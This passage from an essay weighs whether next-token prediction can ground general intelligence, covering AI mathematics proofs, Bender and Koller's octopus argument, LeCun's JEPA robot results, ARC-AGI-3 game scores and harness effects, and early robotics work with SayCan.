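One response is to keep applying reinforcement learning while the model works. But results from Nguyen and colleagues show that long practice on new, hard problems damages performance on old, easy ones. Reinforcement learning may still do less damage than training by imitation. The 2026 survey cites controlled experiments in which it preserved other abilities more reliably when models were trained on mathematics. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* proposes a safeguard that keeps the model close to its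 base version on problems where correct answers are rare, and sharpens it only where the evidence is good.

These methods reduce forgetting during a planned course of training on problems that a program can mark. Learning on the job has neither the plan nor the automatic marking. An employee may learn from one awkward meeting that a client hates surprises, without receiving a score or practising on a second client. A policy gradient method that needs 16 attempts at the same meeting can't learn this from one.

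The other response is to keep the weights fixed and have the harness save the model's notes and reasoning, as in GPT-6 Astra's games. But those games are far shorter than a job, so they don't show whether saved text can replace months of practice.

The missing ability counts against the foundation claim under ARC Prize's definition of general intelligence. Its absence matters less if companies can retrain a model every few months on what earlier versions encountered in use. This would be an unusual way for a person to learn, but a single update could reach every copy of the model at once.

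### Open problems in mathematics

Even if models fail to learn some things on the job, their results in mathematics have made it very hard to defend the claim that their abilities are generally limited to human level. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (October 2026) reported on an AI proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Human experts had already worked through the proof, and one mathematician called the implications "staggering".

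A month later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given point can stray from a standard estimate. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that several checkers had accepted it.

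No text could have taught Claude this proof, because nobody had found one in 167 years. The chess models described earlier beat their teachers by averaging out mistakes, but a majority vote among mathematicians who have all failed to prove a theorem doesn't produce a proof. Claude didn't work alone, however. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. So the proof doesn't show what Claude can do unaided, but a system that could only reproduce what people already know is unlikely to have made that suggestion.

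Mathematics also suits these methods unusually well. A checker like Lean gives a reward that is very hard to get with an invalid proof, and it lets a system make many attempts and discard those that fail. A base model's rare successes would therefore be more useful in mathematics than in most work. But a checker can only confirm that a step is valid, not that it helps complete the proof, so a long proof still needs a model that usually chooses good steps.

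DeepSeek published its recipe for R1-Zero down to the number of answers per question. Anthropic and OpenAI say that their strongest models combine pre-training with reinforcement learning and other post-training, but they publish much less detail. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much each stage contributed to these proofs. To find out, someone would have to give the base model the same problem, guidance and computing power.

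The proofs support the claim that next-token prediction can serve as a foundation, at least for mathematics, because they came from a pre-trained language model with further training and, as far as anyone has announced, no new paradigm. They give little support to the claim that predicting text is enough in practice without other training. They also don't refute Sutton's position, because he had already set mathematics aside as a special case.

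## How much of the physical world text conveys

Mathematicians can write down everything needed to check a proof, but cooks and carpenters write down very little of what they do with their hands. Some critics conclude that text can't teach a model what words refer to. Others think text teaches a model something, but contains too little about the world to produce general intelligence.

### An octopus on the telegraph line

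Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

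The octopus handles small talk well, because a reply only has to fit the conversation. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but B used to praise A's ideas, so the octopus praises this one and A suspects nothing. Then a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon. The octopus has only stock replies to offer, and none of them will help.

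Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, or what people use the expressions to get across. The relation is a set of pairs (e, i), and to understand an expression e is to recover the intent i. Intents concern things outside language, such as a window that someone wants opened. Text contains only the expressions, so they argue that a system trained on text alone can't learn the relation, however much text it is trained on. If they are right, next-token prediction on text isn't enough for general intelligence.

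The argument's weak step is the assumption that a system that sees only half of each pair can learn nothing about the other half. Othello-GPT was trained only on lists of moves, yet its internal representations tracked the board, because the board had determined which moves were legal. The world similarly shapes what people write. But Othello-GPT could not recognise a real Othello board, and the octopus might likewise learn a great deal about how coconuts, ropes and bears are related without being able to pick out a coconut.

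### What the critics' arguments predict

Bender and Koller say that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". When they gave GPT-2 the bear emergency, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give sensible advice, but they were also trained on images and human ratings, which the argument exempts, so their success doesn't clearly refute it. Still, much of that advice is in print, and a language model, unlike the octopus, has been trained on it. Bender and Koller argue that the quantity of text is irrelevant because people always have new things to say, but quantity seems to have mattered a lot for requests that a written answer can satisfy.

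Bender and Koller also imagine a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub and then asked to run a program. They say it couldn't, because it would have seen no examples of inputs and outputs. Colleagues pointed out that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which list inputs along with the correct outputs. Bender and Koller accepted this but counted the tests as partial grounding, for a learner equipped to interpret them. This is a large concession, because ordinary writing also pairs situations with their outcomes, and if that counts as grounding, language models have never trained on form alone. For example, recipes describe what happens to dough left in a warm place, and accident reports describe what happens to a lorry that takes a bend too fast.

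Dutch children who watched German television didn't learn German from it, and infants learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart when they heard them from a person in the room but not from recordings. This suggests that children need interaction to learn a language, but it doesn't show that a very different learner with far more text would need it too.

In *AI and the limits of language* (2022), the philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun argue that a system trained on text alone will never approach human understanding, because most human knowledge isn't linguistic. Furniture instructions, for instance, often consist entirely of drawings. "Never" is hard to test, but if they are right, a gap will remain on tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge even with more text, and data from other senses will narrow it.

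LeCun made a more specific prediction on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, when he said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it. He thought no text explains this because everyone already knows it. Within about a year, language models were answering the question correctly. Text may seldom state the rule, but it describes many trays, carts and tables with things on them. However, knowing that the object will move requires much less understanding than knowing how hard to push, and LeCun's wider claim doesn't depend on this example.

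### Colours, directions and word ratings

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) tested whether models can learn the structure of sensory experience from text alone. They compared text-only models' representations of colour words with a colour space in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to people. Colours that look similar tended to have similar representations, and the match was closer for warm colours than for cool ones.

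This fits the idea that the octopus could learn relations without knowing what they relate. A model may represent orange as lying between red and yellow, but that doesn't establish which light is orange. If someone then shows the model red and yellow, it could work out where orange should be.

In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) tested whether language models could learn to connect words to simple representations of space and colour. They gave models a few examples of grids written out as text, each with a label such as "left" for the position of a marked cell. The largest version of GPT-3 could then label new grids, and it could sometimes use direction words that had not appeared in the examples. It could do this even when the researchers rotated the whole set of directions, so it wasn't only repeating familiar uses of the words.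 Smaller models struggled. A similar test used colours written as numerical codes. Grids and codes are still symbols, so the models had no direct access to the physical world, but a handful of examples was enough for the largest one to apply a whole system of words in a new setting.

The match is much worse for touch, taste and movement. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Qihui Xu and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) compared how people and models rated about 4,400 words. The ratings covered features unrelated to the senses or movement, such as emotional tone, as well as how strongly people experience what the word refers to through each sense and which parts of the body they use to act on it. The models' ratings were closest to people's on the non-sensorimotor features, less close on sensory features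 and least close on motor ones. Models that had also trained on images were closer to people on visual features.

That is roughly the pattern Browning and LeCun would expect. The result is especially informative because the answers are easy to put into words, so the models didn't fail because they had no hands. But rating how much a word involves the foot is an odd task, and a model that does it poorly may still give good advice about kicking a ball. The models with and without image training also differed in other ways.

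### Bytes of text and bytes of sight

LeCun often puts the poverty of text in numbers. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he told an audience in July 2026 that the public text on the internet, about 10¹⁴ bytes, is roughly as much data as reaches a child's visual cortex in four years. The calculation for the child is

16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes per second ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

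The 16,000 hours are about 11 hours a day for four years. The rate is based on about a million nerve fibres from each eye, each carrying roughly one byte per second. Someone reading 250 words a minute takes in about 25 bytes per second, 80,000 times less than through the eyes' nerve fibres. At that speed, reading all that text would take more than 120,000 years without a break.

The comparison shows how slowly reading delivers data. But the child and the model receive about the same amount, so the comparison can't show that the model has too little. LeCun's argument also requires that the child's data be more useful for learning how the world works.

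One objection is that most of these bytes aren't useful. By this calculation, a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour receives 7.2 billion bytes and learns almost nothing, while a physics textbook of a million bytes contains the results of centuries of work. LeCun has replied that a learner needs repetition in its data, because a system can't learn to predict something that has no pattern. This is true, but it means the byte count measures the opportunity to learn rather than how much there is to learn.

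Counting bits doesn't show which information matters, even if the data is compressed first. Chinchilla compressed Wikipedia far more than it compressed photographs, so by that measure a byte of photograph holds more information than a byte of text, but much of that information is the exact brightness of individual pixels. The culprit's name in the detective novel, by contrast, mattered a great deal but carried only a couple of bits.

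People who are blind from birth receive none of these visual bytes, yet they develop language and general intelligence. General intelligence therefore doesn't require two million bytes of vision per second, and what a learner can do with its senses may matter more than how much data they deliver. Blind people still hear, touch and move, though, so they don't learn from text alone.

### Predicting a scene without its pixels

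LeCun worked for years on training networks to learn about the world by predicting the next frame of a video, as language models predict the next token. He now thinks this is the wrong approach. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview with James Manyika of Google, he explains that a language model can give a probability to every possible next token because the vocabulary is finite. But there are around 10 to the power of 473,000 possible colour images of 256 by 256 pixels, and no network can list a probability for each.

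The number of possible images isn't decisive by itself, because the chain rule can break an image into small pieces, just as it breaks a text into tokens. Chinchilla compressed photographs this way. LeCun says that attempts to "tokenize the world" like this don't work very well, because the earlier frames of a video don't contain the details needed to predict the later ones pixel by pixel. This is a better argument than the one about the number of images, because it concerns what such training rewards. In a video of a street, the unpredictable flutter of every leaf adds to the loss. Whether a cyclist is about to turn affects few pixels by comparison, so a network can use most of its capacity on details that don't help it decide what to do.

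Scientists avoid this by choosing what to ignore. The ideal gas law relates the pressure of a gas to its volume and temperature, and leaves out the position of every molecule. LeCun wants networks to learn such simplifications for themselves, using a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns what the network sees into a list of numbers, called a representation, and a predictor works only with representations:

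loss = distance between (predicted representation of the hidden part) and (actual representation of the hidden part)

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained at Meta on video clips with patches missing. The encoder processes the visible patches, and the predictor uses the result, plus the positions of the missing patches, to predict how those patches would be represented. A second copy of the encoder processes the complete clip to produce the target representations. The network doesn't have to predict the pixels of a fluttering leaf, and if the fluttering is unpredictable, the encoder can reduce the loss by leaving it out of the representation.

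This freedom creates a risk that next-token prediction doesn't have, called collapse. An encoder that produced the same numbers for every video would make prediction trivial and bring the loss to zero. Assran and colleagues prevent this by making the second encoder a slowly updated average of the first, and by not training it directly to make its outputs easier to predict.

A subtler drawback of JEPAs is that a low training loss is weaker evidence of what the model has learned. The text fixes a next-token predictor's targets, so a perfect predictor has captured every pattern in that text. A JEPA partly determines its own targets, so it can predict them perfectly even after discarding important information. Researchers still have to check whether its representations keep what a robot needs.

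### How V-JEPA 2 controls a robot arm

Assran and colleagues trained a billion-parameter encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. A network trained only on video doesn't learn what its own actions would do, so they then froze the encoder and trained a smaller predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings. Each recorded action was seven numbers giving the change in the gripper's position, angle and opening. The predictor had to predict the representation of the next frame from the current representation and an action.

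To make the arm do something, people give the system a photograph of the desired result. It then searches for actions:

1. It encodes the current camera image and the goal photograph.
2. It samples hundreds of random actions, or sequences of actions, and predicts the representation that each would lead to.
3. It keeps those that end closest to the goal's representation, samples new ones around them, and repeats this several times.
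4. It carries out only the first action of the resulting plan, looks at the new camera image and starts again.

Like Hutter's AIXI, the system has a predictor, a separate planner and a goal from outside, but it uses distance from a photograph instead of reward. This arrangement also helps it tolerate mistakes. In one test, the action it rated best was in the right direction but only about half as long as the correct one, an error that the next round of planning can reduce.

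The researchers tested it on arms in two labs that didn't appear in the training data, with ten attempts per task in each. They compared it with Octo, an earlier model that copies recorded robot actions, after training Octo further on recordings from the same collection. These are the average success rates.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Move to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
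| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

The V-JEPA 2 paper also tested Cosmos, a video-generation model adapted to plan in the same way. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never picked up and placed an object successfully. This supports LeCun's view that generating every detail is a poor way to plan, although Cosmos evaluated only a tenth as many actions because it was so slow.

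These results are impressive for 62 hours of robot data, but people did much of the planning. For picking up and placing, they supplied two intermediate photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, and the system switched between goals after a fixed number of steps. In the comparison with Cosmos, it searched only one action ahead. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. The percentages are rough because they come from so few attempts, and the system even succeeded more often at picking up and placing a box than at merely grasping it.

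Assran and colleagues report that V-JEPA 2 also accumulates errors when it looks several steps ahead by feeding its predictions back in as inputs. LeCun considers this problem fatal to language models, but since V-JEPA 2 shares it, his formula for compounding errors isn't a reason to prefer a JEPA. A JEPA changes what the network predicts, but it can still predict one step at a time from its own earlier output.

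### Newer models and LeCun's company

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's successor, which does more to address this problem. Half of the model's training loss comes from predictions based on its own earlier predictions. The researchers trained predictors with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on 6,692 hours of recorded actions from 12 kinds of robot. Prediction error fell smoothly as computing power increased, which let them forecast the quality of larger models from smaller ones. Language models have been predictable in this way for years, which helped justify spending so much on them.

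Models with lower error also controlled the robot better. In real-world tests, models with at least 2 billion parameters kept hold of an object after grasping it, while smaller ones often opened the gripper by accident. RoboJEPA needs only a single photograph of the intended final result, whereas V-JEPA 2 also needed pictures of the intermediate steps.

*LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) addresses the search for plans. Random sampling works very poorly as plans get longer, so the small model, with about 17 million parameters, also learns from recordings which actions are likely. It starts with plans based on those actions, then uses its predictor to improve them. On simulated tasks that involve contact with objects, success rose from 28.6% for an earlier JEPA to 89.7%. When the goal was 100 steps away, success rose from 10.9% to 46.2%, so most attempts still failed. Much of the improvement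 seems to come from combining planning with imitation, rather than from replacing imitation.

None of these results comes from AMI Labs, the company LeCun founded after leaving Meta in November 2025. FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs* reports that the company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, and gives May 2028 as the median forecast for its first public release. In September, its vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). V-JEPA 2 came out of Meta months before AMI Labs existed, though French Tech Journal credits the V-JEPA models to AMI Labs. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that papers from LeCun's own circle found current JEPA models to be brittle. The evidence for the architecture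 is promising, but AMI Labs has yet to show that it leads to anything like general intelligence.

### What training on images changes

Leading language models now train on images as well as text. Typically, an encoder turns patches of an image into vectors, which go into the same sequence as the text tokens, and the model learns to predict the accompanying text. A photograph of a coconut with the caption "a coconut" supplies the link between word and object that the octopus lacked. Bender and Koller accept that such data could teach meaning to the extent that it represents what people intend, so by their own account the octopus argument still applies to the claim that predicting *text* is sufficient, but not to these models.

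Training of this kind also avoids much of LeCun's objection to predicting pixels. A model that predicts a caption from a photograph doesn't have to predict details such as individual leaves, because the person who wrote the caption has already chosen what matters. But the model learns mainly about the things people mention. People write captions about a woman holding an egg, but they rarely mention how tightly she is holding it.

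Video can fill some of these gaps, and developers can combine it with language. Assran and colleagues connected their video encoder, trained without any text, to a language model. The combined model scored 84.0% on PerceptionTest, a set of questions about videos, the best result at the time for a model of its size. LeCun said in an April 2026 lecture at Brown that language models are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). That claim is much easier to defend for a model trained only on text than for one connected to a video encoder like his own.

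Pictures and video don't show a model what its own movements would do, but it may not need many examples to learn this. V-JEPA 2 was trained on about 16,000 hours of video for every hour of robot data, much as GPT-3 needed only a few labelled grids after training on a vast amount of text. Both models seem to have learned most of the structure by observation and needed relatively little data to connect it to something new. The connection was weakest in tasks that required fine control. The robot failed three times out of four to grasp a box, which required opening its fingers by just the right amount with only a camera and the position of its gripper to guide it.

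## Games as a test of learning by acting

Pressing a key is easier than grasping a box, so a game can test whether a model learns from its own actions without testing its motor control. To win an unfamiliar game, a player has to try things and see what happens, work out what counts as winning, remember the results and plan ahead. If language models can only reproduce what people have written, they should fail at a new game, because nobody has written about it.

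Language models at first did poorly even on old games. On BALROG, a collection of games published in late 2024, the best models got less than 2% of the way through the dungeon game NetHack. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet won three of the eight badges in Pokémon Red, a game that many children finish. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed Pokémon Blue a few months later, with a lot of help from its harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that by July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed using only the screen.

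Pokémon is a weak test of learning, though, because the internet is full of guides to it. A fair test needs games that no training text describes.

### Games without instructions

ARC Prize released such a test, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It has 135 original games, 25 of them public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. A language model receives the grid as text.

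Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The prompt for models begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and otherwise covers only how to submit a move and what carries over to the next turn. The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures, and the designers avoided conventions such as green meaning "go". Players need only very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and can collide. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels require players to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

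Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them finished. On that basis, ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, but this doesn't mean that a typical person would score 100%. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average tester scored 48%.

### Counting actions

ARC Prize's definition of general intelligence concerns how efficiently a system learns, so the score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each completed level,

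level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

where *a* is the number of actions the model took and *h* is a human baseline, roughly the median among the people who completed that level on their first try. If the baseline is 20 actions and the model takes 25, it scores (20/25)², or 64%. If it takes 40, it scores 25%. At 100 actions, five times the baseline, ARC Prize ends the attempt to save money, and by then the level is worth only 4%.

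Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second 2, and so on up to 5, which adds up to 15. Suppose a model matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Then

game score = (1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 ≈ 47%

which is about what OpenAI estimates for the average tester. The total score is the average over all games. (The 1.15 limits the credit for beating people. The paper's text puts the maximum for a level at 115%, while the formula as printed would allow about 132%, but a separate cap keeps any game from exceeding 100%.)

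Squaring makes progress look more sudden than it is, because a model that halves its number of actions quadruples its score. A model that finished every level with about 3.6 times the baseline number of actions would score 7.8%, and one that needed about 1.26 times the baseline would score 63%. Real scores also reflect levels that the model never finished, so a low score alone doesn't show whether the model used too many actions or failed to finish some levels.

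### From under 1% to 100%

At first, much simpler programs outperformed language models. The winner of a preview competition in August 2025 scored 12.58% with a small network that learned which actions would change the picture, then tried those. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a method that also did much better than leading language models, by systematically tracking the states it had reached. Both methods explored widely instead of working out the rules.

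Models still performed poorly in May 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes 160 replays from two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models usually identified what a key did but failed to build a useful rule from it. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 identified within six moves that one key rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never inferred that it should rotate the container and then pour to reproduce a target pattern.

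Both models also mistook new games for familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and wasted moves on rules that didn't apply. We would expect this from a system that falls back on familiar text. Clearing a level could also mislead them. Opus cleared the first level of another game in 37 actions while relying on the false rule that a click teleported its character. It applied the same rule in the second level, where it no longer worked, and never recovered.

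When GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the figure "scandalous" for a model so good at everything else. Two months later, a model from the same company had an almost perfect score. The table combines scores from ARC Prize with scores from its December announcement, which Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. All the scores come from games that ARC Prize keeps private.

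| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard harness keeps only a model's notes, while the provider adapter also preserves its reasoning and compresses long histories. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. That figure presumably comes from runs with the adapter, since a score of 62.7% would be too low for a model that efficient.

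ARC Prize also ran a competition for open-source systems that work offline. Tufa Labs won it with a score of 72.56%, but the $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed.

These results show that a system built on next-token prediction can learn an unfamiliar game by playing it. But skill at other puzzles doesn't guarantee this ability. Inkling 2 Small, a model that Thinking Machines released in November, solved 96.5% of the puzzles in ARC Prize's first test but scored 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. In the first test, a model sees a few worked examples and has to give the next answer.

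Nobody outside the companies knows how much the leading models were trained on similar games. ARC Prize had reason to suspect such training with its earlier tests. When it gave Gemini 3 Deep Think a puzzle written as plain numbers, the model's reasoning named the colours those numbers stand for in ARC puzzles, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. A company could likewise generate thousands of imitation games and train a model on them with reinforcement learning. The model would still have to work out the rules of each private game, but it would have learned in advance how to go about it. The human testers' only such preparation was whatever they got from ordinary video games.

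### What the harness let the model remember

OpenAI argued in July that GPT-5.6 Sol's low score was largely due to the harness. The model does much of its thinking in private messages before each move, which the harness deleted afterwards. The model still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and guesses behind them, so it had to interpret the game again at each move.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the history exceeded 175,000 characters. One picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history could hold only about 42 pictures. A late level of one public game takes people about 50 actions. A model could therefore lose the start of a level before finishing it, along with everything it had seen on earlier levels.

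OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the model's private reasoning and used compaction, which replaces the older parts of a long conversation with a summary. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. It spent less time reasoning before each move because it could continue from its earlier reasoning.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5's score comes from the private games, which are harder. The article also reports a reply from François Chollet, who designed the test and co-founded ARC Prize. He objected to harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general settings that every customer can use, provided the settings and costs are clearly reported. This distinction is reasonable because a setting that OpenAI also uses in ChatGPT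 contains no hints about ARC-AGI-3.

The argument resumed when Astra came out. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with its predecessor's 7.8%, although the two models had used different harnesses. With the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. Constantin also notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". If that setting left little private reasoning to preserve, much of the adapter's benefit must have come from how it handled the history.

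Constantin's title still goes too far. In OpenAI's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol also used retained reasoning and compaction, but it scored only 38.3% on the easier games, while Astra scored 99.9% on the harder ones. Most of that difference must come from the model, though the two harnesses may have differed in other ways.

### Writing the game as a program

In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe Schema, a harness that has a model write its theory of each game as a program.

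The model first decides which groups of cells are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes code that predicts how an action will change the objects. For example, if a key seems to move a red block one cell to the right unless a wall is in the way, the program includes that rule. The harness tests the program against the moves recorded so far, and the model revises it when a prediction is wrong. Once the program works, the model can use it to plan, simulating thousands of moves without using up any real ones.

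In the block-stacking experiment, the researchers specified which facts the network should track. With Schema, the model has to choose them.

Schema reached 98.98% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Karten's *Continual Harness* reports that Opus 4.8 had led ARC Prize's verified ranking at the end of June with 1.5%. Zeng and colleagues changed no model weights, so these models already had the skills the method needed, including writing code and detecting failed predictions. The scores somewhat overstate the method's performance because any game that scored below 80 got a second run with a stronger model or setting, and the researchers kept the better result.

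A bigger reason for caution is that anyone designing a harness has had access to the public games. To show how little a public score can mean, ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on those games by replaying people's moves. It also tested a harness that researchers at Duke University had developed using three of the games. On a variant of one game, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, while on another the model scored 0% with or without it. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its own agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, but as with any such system, the result may depend on how much its designers knew about the games.

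An explicit program may not be necessary. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, uses a method, PRO-LONG, that keeps the whole history in a log outside the model and retrieves only the relevant parts. In the research behind it, PRO-LONG scored about as well as Schema while using between a sixth and a quarter as much billed text. Access to the evidence seems to matter more than the form the model's theory takes.

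### Whether outside memory counts against prediction

A harness that deletes a model's thinking removes part of the input that autoregressive generation relies on, and retaining that thinking restores normal operation. So if a model needs software to retain its reasoning, that doesn't mean next-token prediction has failed. The proof that Llama 4 can carry out any computation also relied on a string outside the network as memory.

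Compaction differs slightly because something must decide what to leave out. But if the model writes the summary, that choice is part of its ability, as it is when a student takes notes.

People rather than the model decided that Schema should state a theory, check it against past moves and only then plan, so they deserve some of the credit for its score. Their procedure is sensible advice for almost any unfamiliar system. GPT-6 Astra needed less of this guidance. Its prompt didn't include Schema's procedure, yet ARC Prize found that it turned the games into logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking their state.

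Checking a theory against recorded moves also guards against false theories, such as Opus's theory about teleporting clicks. A harness that preserved all of Opus's reasoning would have preserved that mistake too.

So outside memory doesn't count against the format or foundation claims if it is general and the model determines how it is used. But it addresses only part of Sutton's objection to fixed weights, because people who finished a game typically took about eight minutes, and a history that short is fairly easy to store and search.

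### What turn-based grids leave out

In ARC-AGI-3, nothing moves until the player acts. ARC Prize chose this design to test reasoning rather than reflexes. The score also counts only actions in the game, so a model can reason for any length of time, or run a program that simulates thousands of moves, without losing points. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) calls this "zero-cost internal computation".

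The computation for Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in that private set. ARC Prize paid its testers no more than $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or at most about $21 per game. By this measure, people were still far more efficient in September, although the cost of a given level of AI performance tends to fall quickly.

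Models also perceive the games differently from people. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception limits models on ARC-AGI-3 more than planning does. In a grid written out row by row, a cell is 64 places away from the one directly below it, so a model has to reconstruct shapes that a person sees at a glance. ARC Prize disagrees, because models with suitable harnesses solved some games in the same text format. But this evidence doesn't settle the matter, because a harness that lets a model analyse the grid with code may help it perceive as well as plan.

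The other games that GPT-5.6 Sol has played require little speed. Pokémon battles and the card game Slay the Spire wait for the player's next choice. In a driving or shooting game, a player who stops to think for a minute will crash or be shot, even if the plan they come up with is correct.

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, is closer to that situation. It combines a Gemini model with training on gameplay, sees only the screen, and controls 3D games through a virtual keyboard and mouse. It could follow instructions in games new to it, but a person usually told it what to do, so it had less need to work out a goal itself. DeepMind acknowledged that it still had trouble with long tasks and precise control. It also had a short memory, because it needed to respond quickly.

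That is an awkward limitation, given how much memory helped in ARC-AGI-3. Better memory also saved time there. Constantin reports that Astra finished games it solved with both harnesses about 3.7 times as fast with the adapter, because it didn't have to work everything out again. But finishing a puzzle sooner is different from reacting within a fraction of a second, and a near-perfect score on games that wait for the player is little evidence of how well a model would do in real-time games.

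## Robot movements as predicted tokens

A robot stacking dishes has to act in real time, as in a driving game, and also has to handle weight and friction. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. People now call this Moravec's paradox. An AI that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis before robots could reliably use a dustpan would fit the pattern. Moravec argued that seeing and moving feel effortless to us because our ancestors had hundreds of millions of years to perfect them, while abstract reasoning feels hard because it is recent.

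Critics can point to more specific obstacles than the paradox, which doesn't show that prediction can't produce physical skill. One is that there are few recordings of movement to learn from. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) reports that Google's staff spent 17 months operating 13 robots by remote control to record about 130,000 demonstrations. If each demonstration contains 50 commands of eight numbers, the total is 52 million numbers. GPT-3 trained on nearly 6,000 times as many tokens, 300 billion, from text that people had already written for other reasons.

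Even a large set of recordings may leave out information a robot needs, such as how hard a person presses on a stiff key while turning it. People don't write this down, and cameras don't record it. A robot may also have very little time to act. A glass that falls off a 75-centimetre table hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds, whereas a chatbot has no fixed deadline for producing a sentence.

### Choosing the steps in words

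Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, avoided these obstacles by using a language model only to decide what to do. Their system, SayCan, had a set of short skills, each with a description such as "pick up the sponge". Other networks, which the researchers had trained separately, moved the robot. At each step, SayCan calculated for every skill

score = P(description of the skill | instruction and steps so far) × P(skill succeeds | current situation)

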